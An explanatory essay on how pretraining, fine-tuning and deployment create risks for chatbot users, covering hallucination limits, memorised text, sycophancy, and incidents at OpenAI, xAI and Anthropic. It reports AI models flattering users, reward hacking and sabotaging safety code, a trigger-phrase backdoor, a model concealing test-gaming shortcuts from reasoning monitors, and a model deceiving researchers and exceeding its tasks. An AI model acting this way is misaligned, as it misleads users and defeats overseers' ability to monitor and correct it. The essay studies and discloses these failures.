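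Pretraining works well for grammar and spelling because the same patterns appear millions of times in the training text. The text also shows that a date follows the words "was born on", but if a person never appears in it, the best prediction of their birthday spreads the probability over all 365 dates. The software then picks one date, which will be wrong 364 times out of 365, though the sentence will be as fluent as a true one.

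Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. All three answers were wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, proved that cleaner training data would not solve the problem. Their proof links writing true statements to recognising them.

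Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. A researcher can use any language model to take this test, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off. The cut-off is one divided by the number of possible false statements. The model's error rate when writing then has a lower limit:

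error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance. For a language model, δ is the gap between how often it writes statements to which it gives a probability above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if δ were large, scaling some of the probabilities up or down would lower the average penalty.

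The factor of two comes from the two ways a model can fail the test. If it gives a false statement a probability above the cut-off, it will write that statement at least twice as often as the statement appears in the test. The other failure is giving a true statement too low a probability. A calibrated model writes low-probability statements about as often as the training text contains them, but far more of the possible low-probability statements are false than true, so most of the ones it writes are false.

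Suppose the model misjudges 10% of birthday statements and δ is 1%. For each person, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. The model must then give false birthdays at least about 18.5% of the time.

### The birthdays that appear once

Researchers can estimate this limit for birthdays without running the judging test, by counting how many of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements are the only mention, the singleton rate is 20%, and a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

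The model may remember the 200 birthdays that appear only once in its training text. They matter because they can be used to estimate how many birthdays are missing from the text, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds someone has seen today belong to species she has seen only once, then about a fifth of the next birds she sees will probably belong to species she hasn't seen at all. Likewise, about 20% of further questions about birthdays will concern people whose birthdays are not in the training text, and a calibrated model will give dates for them anyway.

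The exact lower limit on the error rate is the singleton rate minus δ and two corrections. The first correction is 2/364, or about 0.5%. The second is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, the second correction is about 1.5%, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% minus δ. With one million examples, it is nearly 12%, and the minimum error rate falls to about 8% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so calibration doesn't guarantee a much lower error rate.

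Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which left out users' questions and replies of "I don't know". Both versions simplify by assuming that the training text contains no errors, and false source data would make matters worse. They also assume that the facts are arbitrary, so nobody could work one out from the others, and that there is only one way to write each fact. The newer version also assumes that people ask about things in the same proportions as the training text covers them. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails.

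The theory fits some experience well. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, points out that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training text. Dates from obituaries and details from the minutes of town meetings may appear only once. Users should therefore expect more errors when they ask about a local planning decision than when they ask about Paris.

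The singleton rate, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, explains invented book and article references less well. Authors publicise their work, so most titles should appear several times, yet models have been notorious for making them up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Other weaknesses in a model can therefore push its error rate above the minimum set by the singleton rate.

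### How a model can escape the limit

The limit applies only to base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". By their theorem, a language model that made no errors would have to be badly calibrated. Later training can make a model badly calibrated, so the theorem doesn't rule out eliminating errors at that stage, although training that rewards confident guessing makes this harder.

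Declining to answer makes a model less useful. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that a system can avoid hallucination by declining every question, and studies how many it can be guaranteed to answer without hallucinating. *Innovation* (2026) proves that a model which makes statements beyond its training text must hallucinate at a comparable rate, even if that text is very large. If the model spreads its probability over many new statements, most of them will be false, and if it concentrates it on a few, it has no reliable way to pick the true ones. This reasoning applies better to facts such as birthdays than to arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rule can write a new sum correctly.

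*KGHaluBench* (2026) tests what models write about people, places and other subjects. Two small models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Gemma hallucinated on 58.67% of the subjects, while Llama declined more often and hallucinated on 30%. But GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions, which would frustrate people using them as chatbots.

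A provider can also make a model decline to answer more selectively. Kalai and colleagues had four models each answer 4,326 factual questions twice, then judge whether their own two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system gave no answer. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%. The method is easy to build, but it needs extra computing for every question and misses errors that a model makes consistently.

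A model can also avoid some errors by searching the web instead of relying on what it learned in pretraining. Searching doesn't help when the fact isn't online or when the model miscalculates. Kalai and colleagues add that a model trained to guess may still guess after a search finds nothing.

### How often current models are wrong

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests how well models recall facts in business, health, law, science, the humanities and software engineering. A program writes the questions from reliable texts, and people review them (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The test penalises a model for wrong answers but not for declining to answer.

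In December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best results, answering 79% of the questions correctly at its highest setting. Its net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong) was 67, so it was wrong on about 12%. It declined or partially answered the other 9%.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right. Fable 5.2's rate was about 57%, so when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than not. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%. A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows a lot, since LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, had a rate of 8%.

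These questions are harder than most of what people ask. When Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy. An error rate of 12% is therefore probably an overestimate for everyday use, but it may be a fair guide for someone asking a specialised question without web search. Kalai and colleagues also say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models.

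### Text the model has memorised

A model sometimes memorises a passage from its training data and can reproduce it word for word. Researchers measure this by giving the model 50 tokens from a book and calculating the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, which is the product of the probabilities of each token. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, the probability of the whole continuation is about 61%, but at 90% per token it is about 0.5%. A high probability is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, because hardly any passage is that predictable to a model that hasn't memorised it.

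*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measures how much of 200 books was memorised by 14 models with public weights. Most of the models had memorised little of some books, but the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 appeared to have memorised most of several books, including some in full.

Outsiders usually can't calculate these probabilities for a closed commercial model, so they have to extract the text itself. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes an attempt with four commercial models and fourteen books. The researchers gave a model the beginning of a book and tried to make it continue. In most cases, they got nearly exact text from at least part of the first chapter before the model began producing different text. They recovered almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*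 and *1984* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. They usually ran the procedure only once per book, so other attempts might have recovered more, and they warn against using the results to rank the models.

In both studies, researchers tried to extract text they already had, so the results don't show how often an ordinary user receives a copied passage. But a user who receives one might never know. Suppose a café owner asks for a paragraph about sourdough for her website, and two of the sentences come from a food writer's book. They look like the rest of the paragraph, and the model can't look up where they came from. She could paste them into a search engine, but that would miss a book that isn't online. If the writer complained, the café owner would generally have to deal with it under the terms of service.

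Private text is even harder to recognise. If a landlord asks a model for a sample reference letter, the name and phone number in it could be invented or belong to a real tenant whose letter ended up on the web. Searching for the number might find the tenant, but few people would think to search for details they assumed were made up. The book studies didn't measure this risk, and a model may be less likely to reproduce private details that appear only once than a novel copied widely online.

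Preventing all memorisation would stop a model from reproducing exact wording that users often want, such as the text of a law or a line of Shakespeare. The pretraining penalty is calculated the same way for a statute as for a stranger's letter. To limit unwanted copying, developers can remove duplicates from the training data, leave some tokens out of the penalty, as the Apertus team did, or block long matches with known books before an answer reaches the user.

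### Risks nobody can list

Pretraining produces a system that will attempt almost any task people can put into words. No one specifies in advance what it should be able to do, so its developer finds out by testing it. The developer of a new blood pressure pill, by contrast, knows what the pill is for and can watch for harm in the people who take it.

Some failures are hard to imagine beforehand. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three. Other leading models did no better, with answers as high as seven. A related model that spelled the word out letter by letter correctly answered one. The failure makes sense once you know that the model reads tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters, but few people would have listed it as a risk for a program that could write a decent essay.

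Testing can also miss rare failures. If a developer tries 3,000 questions of some kind and every answer is right, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At a service the size of ChatGPT, even a failure that affected one user in a million would reach 1,200 people a week.

Medical researchers handle dangers that nobody can identify yet by telling volunteers roughly how much is known. A volunteer in a drug trial might learn that 40 people have taken the drug, that none has taken it for longer than six months, and that nobody knows what it does to the liver after that.

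The study's independent review also protects her, regardless of how much she knows, and she can leave at any time. The Common Rule, which governs federally funded research in the United States, requires researchers to tell participants, where appropriate, that a treatment may have unforeseeable risks and that the researchers will share important new findings with them. It also forbids consent forms that release researchers from liability for negligence. Most AI companies' terms of service try to release the company from that liability.

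### Whether "the model may be wrong" is enough

A provider could answer that its warning serves the same purpose as the trial's consent form. Almost everyone who uses a chatbot knows that it makes mistakes. The possible mistakes are endless, so a general warning is the honest way to describe them, and nobody thinks an encyclopedia needs to say more. A user can check an answer before acting on it, whereas a volunteer can't undo swallowing an experimental drug. Users also use the chatbot for their own benefit, while a trial often exposes people to risk mainly to benefit future patients.

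This is right for many uses. Someone who asks for a better opening line for a speech can tell immediately whether the reply is good, and a programmer can run the code to check it. They know what they are accepting, and a mistake does them little harm.

But answers are hardest to check when the user doesn't know the subject. An accountant can spot a wrong tax rule in seconds, while her client has to find the rule, understand it and work out whether it applies to him, which is what he wanted the chatbot to do. Suppose 12 answers in 100 are wrong, nothing marks which ones, and each answer takes ten minutes to check. To find all the errors, the user would have to check all 100 answers, which would take almost 17 hours. If the model had declined those 12 questions, the user could have looked them up in two hours. The theory of singletons also implies that the facts a model is most likely to get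 wrong are often the ones that appear in the fewest sources, which makes them harder to check.

The trial volunteer was told the limits of existing knowledge, which the warning "The model may be wrong" also omits. It would be more useful to tell users that the model is reliable on widely discussed subjects, much less reliable on details that few sources mention, and untested in certain languages. A provider could tell them this even if it couldn't predict any specific mistake.

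Whether two medicines are safe to take together is less arbitrary than a person's birthday, but if almost no Burmese text discussed the subscriber's pair, the model may have done little better than guess. A warning that the model might be wrong would have applied equally to every other answer it gave her, including the good ones.

### The five questions for pretraining

Ordinary users understand the usual warning about mistakes, but it leaves out how often mistakes happen and on which subjects. Outside tests such as AA-Omniscience show that at least part of this can be measured. Users could easily understand that obscure facts are riskier than famous ones. Copied text is harder to guard against, because even a user who knows that copying happens can't tell when it has happened to her.

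Users have some choice between models that guess and models that decline to answer, if they know where to look up the difference, but they can't choose a leading chatbot built without pretraining. Ziems and colleagues observe that most end users have relatively little control over how these models are designed. Users can control how much they rely on an answer, which helps them more if they can recognise a mistake.

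Some of the risk is residual, meaning that it remains after reasonable precautions, because no developer can give a model every fact or foresee every failure. There is a proof that base models must hallucinate, but providers don't have to sell a base model as a chatbot, so some wrong answers are avoidable. A careful provider could have the model decline more often when its answers to the same question disagree and a mistake could injure someone. The provider could also block the model from reproducing whole books, though a stray sentence from one might get past any reasonable precaution.

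A user has therefore accepted the risk of ordinary mistakes that she can check with reasonable effort. She hasn't accepted the risk of a confident guess on a serious matter when the provider had evidence that the model was unreliable on that subject and didn't disclose it. She can also accept the risk of failures nobody could have listed in advance, if the provider is honest about what it hasn't tested, keeps looking for failures, and tells users what it finds.

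## Risks from fine-tuning

During fine-tuning, the developer rewards a model for some answers and not for others. A model trained to give answers that people like can end up flattering them. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the developer meant to leave alone, or teach a model to hide a fault instead of correcting it.

### From example answers to a reward

The developer usually starts with example replies from people or existing models, and the model learns to predict these the same way it learned to predict web pages. But writing excellent replies is slow, and most people find it easier to say which of two replies is better.

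So the developer next has raters pick which of two replies they prefer, and uses many of these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to score any reply. In the usual version, if one reply scores *d* points more than another, the predicted chance that a rater prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73%.

In the last step, called reinforcement learning, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training software makes high-scoring replies more likely. The software tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

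E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here *x* is a request, *y* is a reply and *r* is its score, so the first term is the average score. π is the model in training, and π₀ is the same model before this step. KL measures how much their probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could start producing odd text that scores well, because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments and makes mistakes on text unlike anything they saw.

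If β is small, training can turn a mild preference among raters into something the model does almost every time. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an agreeable reply to a candid one, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.405, and the starting model gives each reply half the time. The formula is maximised when training multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(0.405/β). If β is 1, the trained model gives the agreeable reply 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, it does so about 98% of the time, so users rarely see the candid reply that 40% of raters preferred.

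Several groups' preferences enter the formula through the score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) lists them for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The preferences of the researchers who wrote the raters' instructions also mattered, as did those of the customers whose requests supplied the questions. If another model does the rating, the preferences of whoever trained and instructed it also count. A user's preferences count only if the developer trains on her clicks, which are then a few among millions. The preferences of other people affected by the answers, such as a brother she asks for advice about, don't count at all.

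Raters also judge a reply before anybody has acted on it, which favours replies that are pleasant to read. Researchers call the resulting flattery sycophancy. *Helpful, harmless, honest* describes it as partly an extreme form of helpfulness, since treating the user as right is an easy way to seem helpful. It cites an experiment by Wei and others in which models did far worse at simple sums after a user stated that 1 + 1 = 956446. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written flattering reply to a correct one.

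### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May.

OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

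Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a candid reply one point above a flattering one, while users' clicks score the flattering reply two points higher. If the main signal makes up 80% of the total and clicks make up the rest, the candid reply scores 0.4 points higher overall. If the main signal makes up only 60%, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher, and the model becomes more flattering although nobody at the company wanted that. Users couldn't have foreseen this, because they didn't know the signals or their weights, and someone who clicked thumbs-up on a kind answer had no reason to think she was helping to make the model flatter strangers.

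Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests and tried the update on a small number of users. The results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process had no test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

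Only people inside the company knew about those doubts. An unusually careful user could have read OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. But it discouraged sycophancy, so reading it would have made her more confident in the update.

The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. In its *Model Release Notes* for 25 April, OpenAI mentioned "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. It later admitted that its notes had told users too little, though it couldn't have warned them about a fault it hadn't recognised. It had also found such changes hard to describe in the past. In August 2024, it told users that they tended to prefer that month's update, but that working out how to explain changes in a model's behaviour was still a research problem.

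The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model's responses had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. From 29 April, users could learn from the release notes that the company had withdrawn the update because it made the model too agreeable. But a user who had asked on Saturday 26 April whether to leave her job, and received an enthusiastic yes, would have had to find the notice, remember the conversation and realise that the update might explain the answer.

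The problem may also have begun before the update. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* reproduces a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. If an earlier update contributed, restoring the previous version removed only part of the problem.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also monitors models after release. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, within a week because its automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. Such monitoring may miss flattery, which contains little that a filter would flag.

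### What flattery does to people who ask for advice

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments, with 1,604 people, in which researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon tested how sycophancy affects users. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 people.

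The researchers first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The finding held when the researchers replaced Reddit's verdicts, which can be mistaken, with other people's judgements. They tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which came before the update that OpenAI withdrew. All 11 models are now old, so current ones may do better or worse.

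In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. All participants then gave ratings on a seven-point scale. The table shows how the average ratings of people who got the approving reply or chatbot differed from those of people who got the disapproving one.

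| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

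Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

A warm tone made no significant difference to these judgements. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much. A label saying "written by AI" would therefore probably not protect users from flattery.

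The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, the researchers told the disapproving chatbot to treat people's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so harsh criticism may account for some of the difference. Nobody knew who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some may have been correct to feel in the right. The researchers measured what people intended just after the chat, which may differ from what they later did. Even so, because participants were assigned to groups at random, the results are good evidence that a chatbot's slant can change how people judge their own behaviour after a single conversation.

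Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and reported being 13% more likely to use the same source again. In the earlier version of the study, Cheng and colleagues also report that people described the flattering chatbot as objective or unbiased about as often as they did the critical one. A developer that rewards a model for user approval therefore risks rewarding the replies that distort users' judgement.

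### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers can look for flattery because they know that raters reward it. It is harder to look for emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task changes a model's behavior in unrelated areas.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not mentioning them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were seriously immoral. In some, the model declared that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. In a later version of the work, published in *Nature* in 2026, the rate was as high as 50% for some models.

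The effect disappeared when the user in each example asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, so the harm seems to have come from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. The researchers also trained a version that showed the effect only when a prompt contained a trigger phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have seen nothing unusual.

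Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got similar results in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad medical advice. This suggests that a developer who used a poor set of medical examples could damage a model's answers on other subjects, although the experiment used deliberately bad advice and real training data would be better. The damage may be repairable. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a few hundred good examples restored a model's behaviour.

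MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging code for safety research. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in some tests where it worked as an agent. A user who tested it by chatting would have seen only the good behaviour. The researchers also found ways to prevent the problem, including telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting.

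### A hidden fault and a cancelled release

Developers check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, including shortcuts such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Shortcuts that it did mention fell by 61%, which could easily have looked like success. A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it, and the formula rewards both equally. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

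A user had no way to notice this kind of fault. If her service displayed the reasoning, she would have seen fewer admissions of shortcuts and might reasonably have trusted the model more. Finding the fault requires comparing the reasoning with what the model did over many tasks, and usually only the developer has the records to do that.

OpenAI caught another risk before it reached users. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026)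 summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Fine-tuning is the stage that most directly shapes such behaviour, but these failures don't by themselves show that it was at fault.

In April 2025, OpenAI had given users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts. This time it gave up a product that, according to Gangwar, people expected to be much better at working without human help. This spared users the risk without requiring them to read or agree to anything. But the company chose the tests, set the standard and made the decision, so users still depended entirely on its judgement.

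### The five questions for fine-tuning

Developers disclose some of their aims. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec and describes many of its updates. In March 2026, it told users that it had cut down on teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". A reasonable user would also want to know how often the model agrees with her when she is wrong, but the update entries about tone and style don't include this.

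An ordinary person can easily understand that a chatbot may flatter her. Recognizing flattery in a particular answer is harder, since a flattering answer about her own conduct can look like a fair one. Emergent misalignment is harder to explain, and even experts can't predict which subjects it will affect.

Users can pick a personality for ChatGPT or give it standing instructions, but a chatbot with a cooler tone may still flatter them, since tone made no difference in the experiments. Changing provider may not help much either, because sycophancy was widespread in the models that Cheng and colleagues tested.

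A user can reduce the risk of flattery by asking for the strongest case against her, or by describing a quarrel as if she were the other person. Either takes only a minute, but she has to suspect flattery first. She has almost no control over the model's undisclosed shortcuts.

Some of the risk is residual, because no set of rewards captures exactly what people want and careful tests will miss some odd effects of training. The flattery in the April 2025 update was not residual, because OpenAI knew about the danger, researchers had published ways to test for it, and the company's own testers had doubts. The Astra decision also shows that a developer can hold back a model because of how it behaves.

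In the medicines case, fine-tuning may have contributed to the confident answer if raters preferred a clear yes to advice to ring a pharmacist. If the subscriber had clicked thumbs-up before she took the pills, and the developer had trained on her click, she would have made the model slightly more likely to repeat the mistake with the next person.

She at least found out that the answer was wrong, because she became ill. Someone whose chatbot tells her she was right to stop speaking to her brother may never find out that an apology would have ended the quarrel, because the advice seems fair and makes her feel better. Companies often learn about faults from complaints, but flattered users are satisfied and come back, so the provider's figures may improve as the fault gets worse. A user's satisfaction therefore can't count as acceptance of the risk. She has accepted the risk of some flattery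 if the provider warned her plainly and took reasonable care to limit it, but not the risk of a fault that the provider should have tested for and didn't.

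## Risks from deployment

After fine-tuning, a model's weights usually stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. Its answers can still change, because the provider can change what the model reads before each question, which computers run it and what other software it can use. Users also decide more at this stage than at any earlier one, especially when they let a model spend money or send email for them.

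### What the provider sets and what the user sets

Deployment involves seven main choices, including what to write in the system prompt and whether to compress the model. The provider might use the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions, to tell the model to keep answers short or avoid certain subjects. The provider may also compress the model by storing its numbers less precisely, for instance as 0.73 instead of 0.7347, so that it runs faster and costs less.

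| Choice | What the provider decides | What a user sees | What a user can usually set |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions to the model | Tone and habits, but rarely the text | A personality or some preferences |
| Filters | Which questions and answers to block | A refusal or a suspended account | Almost nothing |
| Routing | Which model or server handles a request | Sometimes a model's name | Sometimes a model from a menu |
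| Compression | How precisely to store the model's numbers | Nothing | Nothing |
| Memory | What to keep from earlier chats | Mentions of things she said before | Whether to delete chats |
| Connected tools | Which apps and websites the model can work with | Requests for access | Which accounts to connect |
| Updates | When to change any of these | Release notes, sometimes | Nothing, except by leaving |

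A user can lose her account because of a filter. Pandit and colleagues describe filters as black boxes because users may not know which words trigger them. Only four of the six providers they studied hinted that a person had any part in decisions to suspend an account.

Most users may keep a provider's default setting even when they can change it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives an example from its programming tool, Claude Code, whose effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. A message in the program explained the change, and users could switch back.

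Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and the company restored the higher default on 7 April. Anthropic had disclosed the lower default and made it easy to refuse, which is about as much control as users can get, but its choice of default still determined what most people received.

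### Changed instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt without authorisation. Grok then started mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim largely without evidence, in replies about unrelated subjects such as business software. Users noticed quickly and shared screenshots.

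VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement xAI posted the next day. xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. The company didn't name the person or explain how the change got through. It had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

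xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks on employees' changes and have a team monitor replies around the clock. Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had changed the public instructions to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other code brought back some old instructions. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

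To find the cause, xAI experimented, in part by removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour changed. It blamed three lines, one of which told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. That instruction might work well for replies to jokes, but it also encouraged Grok to answer hateful posts with more hate.

Publishing the prompts did little to protect users, even though they could read them. The lines that xAI blamed came back through a change to other code, and even xAI had to run experiments to learn which lines had caused the harm. A user who had read them beforehand could hardly have predicted the result.

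People noticed Grok's faults within hours, partly because it was posting offensive things in public. A changed instruction can also do harm that is much harder to see. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between steps and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final reply. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. After users complained about the tool, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests. One showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. Someone who gave the tool 100 tasks would have seen about three extra failures at most, too few to distinguish from bad luck.

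### Faults in running the model

Answers can also get worse when nobody has changed the model or its instructions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the systems that ran Claude in August and September 2025.

One of them was easy to notice. On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers made the software choose tokens that should have been very unlikely, so the answer to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle. The fault affected two of Anthropic's Opus models until 28 August and its Sonnet 4 model until 2 September.

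Another fault could produce an answer that looked normal. The software picks each token from those the model rates most probable. Anthropic used a shortcut to find these quickly, and under some conditions it left out the most probable one. Suppose someone asks whether a museum opens on Mondays, and the model gives "No" a probability of 92%, "Yes" 6% and other words the remaining 2%. If the software leaves out "No", it will print "Yes" about three times in four, and a user who relies on that answer will go to a closed museum even though the model worked properly.

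This fault appeared only sometimes, depending on unrelated details such as which calculations the computer had just done, so the same question could get a good answer once and a bad one the next time. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token because parts of the system calculated at different levels of precision. Engineers added a workaround, which also happened to hide the faulty shortcut. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic confirmed that the fault had affected one model, Haiku 3.5, and suspected that it had affected two others.

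Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that people often complain that a model has got worse when it hasn't. Anthropic's standard tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules, which users have good reason to want, slowed the investigation by limiting which conversations its engineers could read.

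The company opened an investigation in late August. According to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), it had found the causes and put fixes in place by 12 September. It published the full explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

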